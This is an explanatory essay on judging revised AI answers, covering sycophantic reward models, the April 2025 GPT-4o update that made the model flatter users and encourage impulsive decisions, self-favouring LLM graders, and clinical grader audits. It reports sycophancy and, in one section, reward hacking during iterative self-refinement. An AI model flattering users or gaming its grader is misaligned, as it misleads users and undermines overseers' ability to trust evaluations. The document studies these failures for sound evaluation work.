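Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. They tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices. It scored an answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

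Five crowd workers without internet access also compared each agreeing answer with a correction that included an explanation. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This was a severe test for both kinds of judge, because each agreeing answer was the one that another reward model had scored as most convincing out of 4,096 attempts.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that newer graders (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version of an answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that their graders agreed only weakly with people on flattery.

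However, the people in both experiments were judging flattery aimed at someone else. Users seem to like flattery more when it is aimed at them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies in which participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first gave the right final answer to 81.9% of questions, the default version to 59.6%, and a version told to agree to 8.7%. Then 200 people each discussed a topic, such as the four-day week, with one of the versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default, and rated the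 accuracy-first version less respectful and less trustworthy than the default.

The discussion topics had no right answer, and the accuracy-first version may have been colder as well as less agreeable, so this result doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. In a second study, 198 people revised their own emails with feedback from one of the versions, and a model grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails.

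More flattery doesn't keep raising approval. Naveed and Fain's most agreeable version did no better with users than the default, which was already quite sycophantic. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), warmth ratings peaked at mild support and usually fell once the flattery became heavy. Users are therefore probably worst at detecting mild flattery, which is also what a revision is most likely to add. A panel of outsiders should be a better check on it than users' own ratings.

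### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

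Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and it relied on the numbers. By Sunday 27 April it could see problems in the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

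OpenAI published no figures from the tests, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update. A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the new version. OpenAI needed someone other than the users being flattered to judge separately whether the answers were flattering.

### Graders that favour their own writing

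In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those written by people or the other models. When two models judged each other's summaries against their own, they tended to favour their own more often than could be correct for both. For example, if GPT-4 rates its own summaries above GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 does the reverse, at least one of them is biased.

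GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The better GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were trained to recognise their own writing, the more they preferred it. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but doesn't prove it. Swapping the labels that named each summary's author reversed the preference of both GPT models on one set of articles and had no clear effect on the other.

A grader may also choose its own bad answer because the question is too hard for it, in which case it would be just as likely to choose another model's bad answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the grader's own inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model, and counted only the extra preference for its own answer as bias. Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time on a reading test,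 but favoured other models' wrong answers even more often, so it had no bias towards itself. Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time on a set of general requests, and 22.9 percentage points of that were bias. Under this test, about half of the earlier findings they rechecked were no longer statistically significant.

The models above are mostly older or smaller, and the evidence on whether newer ones favour their own answers is mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test in which leading models graded answers that included their own, found no strong pattern of self-preference. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every model it tested on image tasks, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen models also favoured one another in nine of 12 pairings, although coin flips would produce nine or more about 7% of the time. A later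 section describes graders that favoured machine-written clinical summaries.

People show no similar preference for human writing. Hosking and colleagues' raters gave human-written reference answers 3.62 out of 5, in the middle of the four models' scores (3.49 to 3.79).

A model grader's bias toward its own writing should largely cancel out when one model wrote both the original answer and the revision. The bias matters more when the grader's model has revised an answer written by a person or another model.

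### What the remedies remove

*Length-controlled win rates* try to estimate how often an answer would win if both answers were equally long. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the method as removing the length term from a regression that predicts preferences. In a simplified form, the regression is:

log-odds that the revision wins = q + b × (extra length)

Here q stands for quality and b for the effect of length. Suppose the revisions are on average 100 words longer, and the regression gives q = 0.2 and b = 0.4 per 100 words. The log-odds are then 0.6, so the typical revision wins 65% of the time. Setting the extra length to zero leaves log-odds of 0.2, or a 55% win rate, so the other ten percentage points come from length.

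The regression can't determine whether the revision deserved those ten points. The correction is right if the extra words are filler, but it removes real quality if they tell the user to back up the database first. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites an analysis which found that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The method also fails if every revision is longer by the same amount, because q and b then can't be separated. It is simpler to ask the reviser to keep to the original length and have the judge check any extra sentences separately.

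Controlling for length won't stop graders from favoring an answer that is informative but wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that model graders of image tasks were over 65% accurate on a test where the more informative answer was usually right. When the more informative answer was right only half the time, they did little better than guessing.

Removing the influence of length can make one reward model more accurate and another less so. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this to five reward models and tested them on school mathematics problems. When the correct answer was the wordy one, one model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, because it had been biased against long answers. Another model, which had strongly favoured long answers, fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing, apparently because it had little basis other than length for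 choosing between answers.

*Style control* extends the regression to formatting. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, adds terms for features such as headings, lists and bold text. This stops a model from climbing the leaderboard just by using more bullets. It also removes credit for helpful formatting, such as numbered steps in installation instructions.

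Scoring accuracy and satisfaction separately avoids this trade-off, because nobody has to decide how much length or formatting should count. Wu and Aji did something similar, asking about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The table compares short correct answers with long answers containing several minor errors.

| Judge | Overall: short, correct | Overall: long, with errors | Accuracy: short, correct | Accuracy: long, with errors |
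|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 970 | 1032 | 963 | 1036 |
| Experts | 1029 | 1024 | 1040 | 1044 |
| GPT-4 | 1096 | 1206 | 1158 | 993 |

Asking about accuracy separately corrected GPT-4's ranking, but the crowd workers still rated the longer answers as more accurate, and the experts hardly distinguished between the longer and shorter ones. The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, which nobody can spot without looking them up.

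Hosking and colleagues also found that people's overall opinion of an answer affects the specific scores they give it. Raters who were shown an answer to a different question marked it as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Separate scores are worth collecting from both human panels and model graders, but the quality of a panel's accuracy score depends on how well its members check the facts.

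Flattery is harder to count than words or bullets, so regression is less useful here. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation the reward model saw, and it then picked fewer sycophantic answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained a reward model on pairs of answers in which the exaggerated version was labeled worse. Its average disagreement with people across the five features they studied fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, which is still high. Either remedy can go too far and penalize answers that agree with a user who is right.

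Using a grader from another model family addresses only self-preference. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for grading, but warns that some bias may remain because different families learn from overlapping text. Switching families also won't remove habits that they share, such as the preference for markdown that Soumik found in models from Google, Anthropic and Meta. The switch can also reduce accuracy if the best grader for a subject comes from the family that wrote the answers. Before giving up that grader, an organiser can run Roytburg and colleagues' check to see whether the grader treats its own bad answers better than other models' bad answers.

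## Comparing an answer before and after revision

A judge may prefer a revised answer because it corrects a mistake, has a tidier layout or both, and the preference alone doesn't show which. It also doesn't show whether the revision replaced something correct with an error.

Suppose the user with the old accounts receives the shortened command, `DELETE FROM users`, and complains that it deletes everyone. The assistant apologises and recommends this instead:

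`DELETE FROM users WHERE status = 'active'`

The revised command no longer deletes every account, which was the user's complaint. But it now deletes the active accounts and keeps the old ones. This is a *new error*, a mistake that the first version did not contain. Asking which version is better doesn't help much here, since neither is safe to run.

It is more useful to ask whether the revision fixed the known fault, whether it added a new error, and whether readers like it more. The answers combine into eight outcomes:

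| Known fault | New error | Readers prefer the revision | Readers prefer the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | No | A real improvement | A sound repair that reads worse |
| Fixed | Yes | One error traded for another, and readers are pleased | One error traded for another, and readers are not pleased |
| Not fixed | No | The old fault in better prose | A wasted revision |
| Not fixed | Yes | A worse answer that readers like more | A worse answer that readers like less |

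A preference rate counts all four outcomes in the third column as successes, although only the top one is.

### A hundred invented revisions

Suppose a company revises 100 answers, 70 of which were right to begin with. Readers who can't check the facts then compare each revision with its original.

| Before and after revision | Answers | Readers prefer the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 56 | 40 |
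| Wrong, then right | 9 | 7 |
| Right, then wrong | 14 | 9 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 21 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 68 |

Revision lowered accuracy from 70% to 65%, because the reviser corrected 9 wrong answers but made 14 right ones wrong. Readers still preferred the revised version in 9 of those 14 cases. The company could truthfully announce that readers preferred the revised answers 68% of the time, but that figure would not show that accuracy had fallen.

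Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, describes such changes with two rates. The *recovery rate* is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, here 9 out of 30, or 30%. The *harm rate* is the share of right answers that it spoils, here 14 out of 70, or 20%. Together they give the change in accuracy:

change = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

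change = (0.30 × 0.30) − (0.70 × 0.20) = −0.05

This reviser fixes 30% of wrong answers (the recovery rate) and spoils 20% of right ones, but accuracy still falls because more of the first answers are right than wrong. The break-even share of right first answers is the recovery rate divided by the sum of the two rates, 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. Revision raises accuracy if the share is lower and reduces it if the share is higher. A reviser that used to help an assistant can therefore start to reduce its accuracy as the assistant's first answers improve.

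### Answers fixed and answers spoiled

Zhang had 29 open models answer test questions and then reconsider their answers without any new information. Two of the results show how much the starting point matters:

| | Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | Llama 3.1 70B, reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 (35.0%) | 122 (35.0%) |
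| Right answers spoiled | 44 (19.1%) | 159 (5.4%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models fixed 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. But the larger model started with 89% right, so it still lost more right answers than it gained. Across the reading questions, revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested. All five revision instructions compared on these questions lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it least.

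A score can stay the same after revision because no answers changed between right and wrong, or because corrections and new errors cancelled out. In Zhang's mathematics test, OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers before and after revision, and none changed in either direction. *Rethinking Video Agents* (2026) compares models' single-pass answers about videos with their answers after several rounds in which they could examine the video more closely. On one test, Qwen 3.7 Flash corrected 250 wrong answers but changed 250 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy did not change. On another, Gemini 3.8 Flash corrected 61.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.2% of its right ones to wrong, so revision doesn't always spoil a large share of right answers.

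People seem to be better than models at reconsidering their answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), people and five models answered questions and then reviewed their own answers. On multiple-choice mathematics, people's average accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0%, while no model's accuracy changed by more than two points. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but these changes were harmful about as often as they were helpful. Most of these models date from 2024, although two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

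Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't get closer to the truth by rereading its own answer, because rereading adds no information. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people also had no new information and still improved. New information should still help a reviser, and it most often comes from a user's complaint.

### Planted faults and real complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether user feedback improves revisions and whether a grader notices when it does. They took 500 difficult requests about software, mathematics and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then planted a fault in each answer in four different ways:

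- It reversed cause and effect, so that a rise in interest rates caused the inflation that had really prompted it.
- It left out a crucial detail, such as the `WHERE` clause in the database command.
- It swapped one name for another, such as a different programming library.
- It reversed a condition, so that an installation meant only for administrators went ahead only for everyone else.

This produced 2,000 damaged answers. Annotators checked a sample of 64 and found that 92% were clearly wrong. The researchers also damaged answers to creative-writing requests, but only 59% of those sampled were clearly wrong, so they left creative writing out of the main results.

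For each fault, Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint that told the assistant how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B then each revised every damaged answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained. They tried to exclude complaints that reflected only personal wishes, such as wanting a recipe to be vegan.

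A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the fault. It saw the earlier answer, the complaint and the revision.

| Revisions that fixed the fault | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 95.6% | 86.3% |
| Planted faults, smaller model | 77.9% | 42.7% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 89% | 70% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 53% | 26% |

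For the smaller model on planted faults, the paper's tables give 80.8% and 49.2%, which fit its breakdown by type of fault. Feedback helped the model by more than 30 points on either set of figures. Vaguer feedback helped less. Telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the repair rate by about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also compared the two revisions of each answer, this time without seeing the complaint. When the larger model had revised answers with planted faults, Gemini chose the version made with feedback in 27.2% of pairs and the version made without it in 37.8%, and rated the rest as ties. This preference may be right, since both versions had usually fixed the fault and the one made without feedback may have been better in other ways.

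The fairer test uses only the pairs in which the revision made with feedback fixed the fault and the other did not:

| Pairs in which only one revision fixed the fault | Number | Grader chose the repaired answer | Grader chose the faulty answer | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 205 | 54.6% | 39.0% | 6.3% |
| Planted faults, smaller model | 574 | 80.8% | 17.3% | 1.9% |
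| Real complaints, larger model | 215 | 34.0% | 62.8% | 3.3% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 274 | 54.0% | 40.5% | 5.5% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues count a tie as a wrong choice, which is reasonable when one answer contains a serious fault and the other doesn't. Excluding ties would raise the share of right choices by less than four percentage points in every row. The grader therefore did well on planted faults with the smaller model's revisions, but only slightly better than chance with the larger model's.

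The grader could detect these faults, choosing the original answer over its damaged copy 97% to 99% of the time. In those pairs the fault was almost the only difference, whereas two separate revisions can differ in every paragraph.

### Why the grader chose faulty answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that a model judges worst where it cannot make the repair itself. They tested this on the 574 planted faults that the smaller model had fixed only with feedback. For each fault, Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's two revisions, one made with feedback and one without. Gemini had also revised the same damaged answers itself. It chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it had fixed the fault both with and without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had fixed the fault only with feedback.

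The 15.5-point gap fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some faults may be harder for both a reviser and a judge to notice. A comparison of two judges on the same pairs adds some support. Qwen3-8B chose the repaired answer 67.6% of the time when judging its own revisions, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 80.8% of the time. The explanation also agrees with Krumdick and colleagues' finding that graders working without a reference answer did well mainly on questions they could answer themselves.

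The difficulty of the fault can't easily explain everything, though. On faults it couldn't fix alone, Gemini 3 Flash was right 72.2% of the time when the smaller model had written both revisions, but only 54.4% of the time when it judged its own revisions. This comparison is rough because the two sets of faults overlap but aren't identical, but it suggests that a fault is easier to overlook in a well-written revision.

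Style seems to be part of the reason, since it can sway a grader by itself. Revisions made with feedback contained a larger share of changes to content, while those made without it contained more changes to style. In a further test, the researchers revised the larger model's faulty revisions again, with and without feedback. In 123 cases, only the second revision with feedback fixed the fault, but the grader chose it just 34.2% of the time.

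The grader was also not given the complaint when it compared revisions. When the same model was given the complaint and asked whether a planted fault was gone, its verdicts agreed closely with people's (kappa 0.81 on 94 answers). A grader that does poorly when asked which answer is better may therefore do well when it is told which fault to look for.

The results from real conversations are much weaker evidence because they depend on knowing which revisions fixed the problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts on this agreed poorly with people's (kappa 0.24 on 63 answers). Real users often say that something is wrong without giving the right answer, so a judge has no clear way to tell whether a revision fixed it.

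The labels showing which revision fixed the problem may mean little for real pairs. For the larger model, the grader chose the revision made with feedback in 34.0% of the real pairs where it was labeled as the only one to fix the problem, and in 32.5% of all real pairs. Random labels would have given much the same result. For planted faults, the figures are 54.6% and 27.2%, so those labels were clearly informative. The 34.0% should not count as evidence that graders prefer faulty answers in real use.

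### Scoring support and preservation separately

Checking whether a revision fixed a known fault doesn't show what else it changed. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to measure both. Its system writes search queries about the points in an answer, looks for evidence on the web, and edits the parts that the evidence contradicts. People then scored the revised answers in two ways.

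*Attribution* is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports. *Preservation* is zero if the revision changes what the original was trying to do. Otherwise it depends on how many characters the reviser inserted, deleted or replaced:

preservation = 1 − (characters changed / length of the original)

A reviser can easily get a perfect score on either measure alone. Replacing the answer with a copy of a web page gives 100% attribution, because the page supports itself, and changing nothing gives 100% preservation. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two with the same formula that combines precision and recall. They compared their system, RARR, with two earlier ones on model-written answers to factual questions:

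| System | Attribution before and after | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 10.4% | 17.1 |
| LaMDA | 18.3% → 30.4% | 21.1% | 24.9 |
| RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 83.1% | 57.0 |

EFEC would rank first if revisions were judged only on attribution, but it often achieved its high score by cutting a whole passage down to one sentence.

High scores on both measures don't guarantee a correct answer. In one case, the original answer correctly said that a television series had aired on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page promoting the series on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV. In another case, the original answer said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected five fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged, so the revised answer contradicted itself.

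The preservation score also weights every character equally. Removing `WHERE status = 'inactive'` and the space before it, 26 characters in total, from a 520-character answer leaves 95% of the text intact. A badly mistaken answer may need a complete rewrite, which would receive a low score. Preservation is therefore better for finding revisions to examine more closely than for deciding whether they are good.

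*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested for damage in longer documents by giving 19 models editing tasks that can be undone, such as splitting a financial ledger into several files and then merging them again. A perfect editor would end up with the original document. After one round trip, the three best models had lost 3% to 6% of the content on average, and after ten they had lost about 25%. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the documents flagged them. These edits are more demanding than most revisions of a chatbot's answer, so the rates don't apply directly to those revisions.

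To measure the losses, Laban and colleagues wrote a separate checking program for each of 52 kinds of document. The one for recipes lowers the score when 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not when it becomes 0.2 kg. They also tried general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a model grader, and none accounted for more than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Writing a purpose-built check seems well worth the effort where one is possible.

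### Revising until the user sounds satisfied

Other systems revise an answer to please the user and may never check it against evidence. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to predict how the user would reply to each draft. If the predicted reply sounds dissatisfied, the assistant revises the draft, up to three times. The user sees only the last version.

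Fixed wording rules classify each user reply as satisfied or dissatisfied. A question mark or a word such as "wrong", "still" or "instead" counts as dissatisfaction. In mathematics, the rules flagged 95.6% of replies to wrong answers and 19.6% of replies to right ones as dissatisfied. Satisfaction may be a worse guide to accuracy with real users, who often can't recognise a wrong answer. The users here were all simulated by another model, which had information about the correct solution, and they complained about wrong answers because they could recognise them.

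The method improved results. The assistant solved 79.6% of the mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for a version trained without the cycle of predicting and revising. A version that kept the cycle but had no training in predicting replies solved 77.8%. The predictions themselves may therefore have added less than two points, which is within the margin of error. The predictions also seemed to help on coding and writing. Zeng and colleagues did not measure anyone's satisfaction, and they name a study with real users as the most important next step.

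Predicting the user's reply to a draft can help a model catch things the user would object to, such as a missing section or the wrong tone. A satisfied predicted reply shows that the model foresees no complaint, but it is poor evidence of accuracy because the same model wrote the draft. If the model doesn't notice that `DELETE FROM users` lacks a `WHERE` clause, it will probably predict a thank-you and stop revising. The prediction also doesn't show that real users would be satisfied, which only their own reactions can establish.

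### What to hide from the judge

A model grader can overrate revisions that its own feedback guided. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 revise 23 college application essays over five rounds, guided by scores and comments from GPT-3.5 acting as the grader. Three people rated each version using the same rubric, and no one saw more than one version of the same essay. The grader's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round.

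When GPT-3.5 graded each essay alone, without the record of earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to human scores. The difference between its scores and human scores was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the grader saw different amounts of the record. GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did. Both models are old, so these results may not hold for newer ones, but starting a new session for the final check takes almost no effort.

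An earlier score can also sway a grader. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored the same 20 texts with and without a note that described the text as a revision, gave the number of the attempt, and reported an earlier score below the pass mark. The researchers had picked that score at random, so it contained no information about the text. Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores on average with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 on a 0–5 scale, and its acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points.

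In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 business messages that another model had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of the labels when it saw only the message, 23.0% when the prompt also said this was a revision, and 11.3% when the prompt included the old label. Seeing the old label seems to have caused most of the drop in corrections. Telling the grader to ignore the note helped in one test but not in another, so it is safer to leave the note out.

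Calling an answer "revised" may still affect its score in other settings. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) gives an example in which a grader scores a refined answer 7 when it sees only that answer and 8 when it also sees the original. Graders can thus favor or penalize a revision, depending on what the prompt implies about its history.

### A procedure for judging revisions

The three questions about a revision need different information and often different judges. Each step below should start in a new session, without the scores from earlier steps.

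1. Write down the correct result as a pass-or-fail criterion before reading the revision. In the database example, "the command deletes the inactive accounts and no others" is a good criterion. "The command no longer deletes everyone" repeats the complaint, and the command that deletes the active accounts would pass it.

2. Check both versions against this criterion, one at a time and without labels. A program is the best judge if the result can be tested, for example on a copy of the database. Otherwise a model grader is suitable if it has the complaint and a trustworthy correct answer. If the complaint only says that something is wrong, a specialist should decide what the right answer is. Checking the first version also catches users who complained about an answer that was correct.

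3. Look for new errors. Ordinary software can list every difference between the two texts, including deletions, which are easy to miss when reading the revision alone. A model grader with documents or a search tool can then check the changed claims one by one, along with later statements that depend on them. A specialist should check a sample of the revisions that the grader passed, and every revision where a mistake could do serious harm.

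4. Ask for a blind preference only when the revision has passed both checks. The best judges are people like the intended users, who see the versions in random order and may call a tie. A model grader can take their place if it has matched such a panel on similar pairs, and it should judge each pair in both orders.

This order keeps a pleasant style from outweighing a factual error. It also saves money because people don't compare versions that the organiser will reject anyway. A revision that fixes the fault but adds an error should go back to the reviser with a description of the new error, since specific feedback produced the most repairs in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment. The new version then has to pass every step again.

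The organiser should separately report the share of known faults fixed, the share of revisions with a new error, and the preference rate among revisions that passed. The second figure needs the largest sample because new errors may be rare.

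## What changes when a model grader replaces an expert panel

Before replacing a panel with a grader, an organiser needs to know which decisions would change. A kappa doesn't show this, so the analyst does a *decision-impact analysis*, which involves taking answers that a panel has already judged, replacing the panel's verdicts with the grader's, and counting the decisions that change.

Suppose a panel scores five revised answers 4, 4, 3, 5 and 2, and a grader scores them 5, 5, 4, 5 and 3. Replacing the panel with the grader changes four of the five scores. But if a company releases every answer that scores at least 4, only one decision changes, because the grader would release the third answer and the panel would not.

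Medicine has the fullest comparisons between graders and expert panels. Two studies from 2026 found large differences, while three others found close agreement.

### Questions from Rwandan health workers

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five model graders with six Rwandan clinicians, using 524 question-and-answer pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Community health workers asked the questions, and five language models and local clinicians wrote the answers.

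The six clinicians, all general practitioners from one district hospital, worked in two groups of three. Two members of each group separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as logical reasoning, possible harm and understanding of the local context. When their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the answer with the third member, who acted as supervisor. The researchers dropped 18 pairs because the clinicians couldn't resolve their differences.

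The graders worked from the same rubric and four examples of human scoring. A grader counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs with at least 95% probability. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the eleven criteria, MedGemma (a model with extra medical training) on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. Some of the failures were inconclusive results rather than clear disagreements.

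GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. With a fixed pass mark, the choice between these two graders could determine whether an answer reached a health worker. Some graders also rewarded length much more than the clinicians did, despite an instruction in the prompt not to reward it. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians and GPT-5, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini.

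Combining the graders into juries helped only a little. A plain average of the five graders matched the clinicians on one criterion. The best jury, which gave most of the weight to Claude and Gemini, matched them on five, one more than Claude alone. Williams and colleagues chose that jury's weights to fit the clinicians' scores on the same answers, so even this gain may be overstated.

No jury of model graders was useful for detecting demographic bias, meaning bias based on a patient's age, gender, ethnicity or income. The graders gave almost every answer full marks for avoiding it, whereas the clinicians saw some bias. An organiser who replaced the clinicians with a jury would lose the check on bias, and would hardly notice the loss in an average over all eleven criteria.

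The clinicians were not an ideal standard either. Even after discussion, the average kappa between two clinicians was only 0.32, compared with 0.22 between a clinician and a grader. The clinicians also favoured answers written by other clinicians, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher score. The crowd workers described earlier showed no such preference for human writing. Local clinicians may have written answers that suited Rwanda better, or the panel may have been biased.

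Model graders cost far less than clinicians. The clinicians earned $9.17 per answer, whereas Claude, the most expensive model grader, cost about $0.12. At those rates, judging all 524 answers costs about $4,800 with clinicians and $63 with Claude.

### Four kinds of German clinical text

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, carried out a full decision-impact analysis. Their material came from a German university hospital, where experts had already judged four kinds of text:

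| Text | Form of verdict | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Scores on seven criteria | Three or four clinicians |
| Summaries of nursing records | Scores on eight criteria, yes or no on two | At least four raters |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | Choice between the two on five criteria | Four clinicians |
| 710 sections of letters explaining cancer recommendations to patients | Error or no error | Two oncologists |

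Pakull and colleagues had six open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run itself, grade the same texts. They tried each model with the experts' criteria alone, with added rules from the experts' training, and with added examples. They also tested a jury of three models. For each type of verdict, they then picked one grader that matched the experts well and compared its verdict with the panel's consensus on every item. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for scores and pairs, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B for errors.

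| Effect of replacing the panel | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different score category | 57.2% | 48.5% to 64.8% |
| Different winner of a pair | 41.7% | 26.9% to 58.4% |
| Major or critical error missed | 10.2% | 5% to 18% |

The 57.2% figure exaggerates the difference, because it counts even a 5 in place of a 4 as a changed category. Replacing the panel with a single clinician would also change many categories. The benchmark for human judges was an average error of 0.53 points on the report summaries and 0.82 on the nursing summaries.

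The direction of the changes matters more. On the report summaries, the grader scored conciseness 1.31 points higher than the panel on average and accuracy 0.66 points higher, but thoroughness 0.48 points lower. A hospital that followed the panel would tell its developers to shorten the summaries and check their facts, while one that followed the grader would ask for more detail. Adjusting each criterion's score by a fixed amount wouldn't solve this, because the grader overrated usefulness on the report summaries and underrated it on the nursing summaries.

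In the pairwise comparisons, the clinicians preferred the human-written discharge summary 84.6% of the time and the machine-written one 7.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. The grader preferred the human-written summary 66.3% of the time and the machine-written one 33.7% of the time, and never called a tie. The grader therefore changed many individual verdicts. It still favored the human-written summaries overall, as the clinicians did, but by a much smaller margin.

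All the graders leaned towards the machine-written text. Pakull and colleagues infer this from the verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the summaries, because most changed in favour of the machine-written one. That test is weak, because a grader that simply favours whichever text comes first would seem to produce the same pattern. The graders' low agreement with the clinicians, who nearly always chose the human-written summary, is better evidence. Even when the human-written summary came first, which helped it, no grader matched the clinicians' majority more than 54% of the time.

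The 10.2% of missed errors is close to a best case, because the chosen grader caught more errors than any other combination of model and prompt. The worst combination caught only 13%. The chosen grader caught that many partly by flagging many sound passages as well, which clinicians at a hospital using it would still need to read.

Pakull and colleagues left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside companies. Their results are therefore relevant to a hospital that must run its own grader, but don't show how well the strongest commercial models would do. Some of the six models also ran in compressed form, which may have made them worse.

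Another German study suggests that a closed model could do better. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine graders judge short answers to medical flashcards, with a reference answer in view. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' consensus, almost equal to the average physician's 0.709 against the other nine. The best open-weight grader, Gemma 3 27B, reached 0.558. But Gemma is a fairly small model, and the flashcards needed only a word or a short term, so the gap may be different for long clinical texts.

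### Three studies with close agreement

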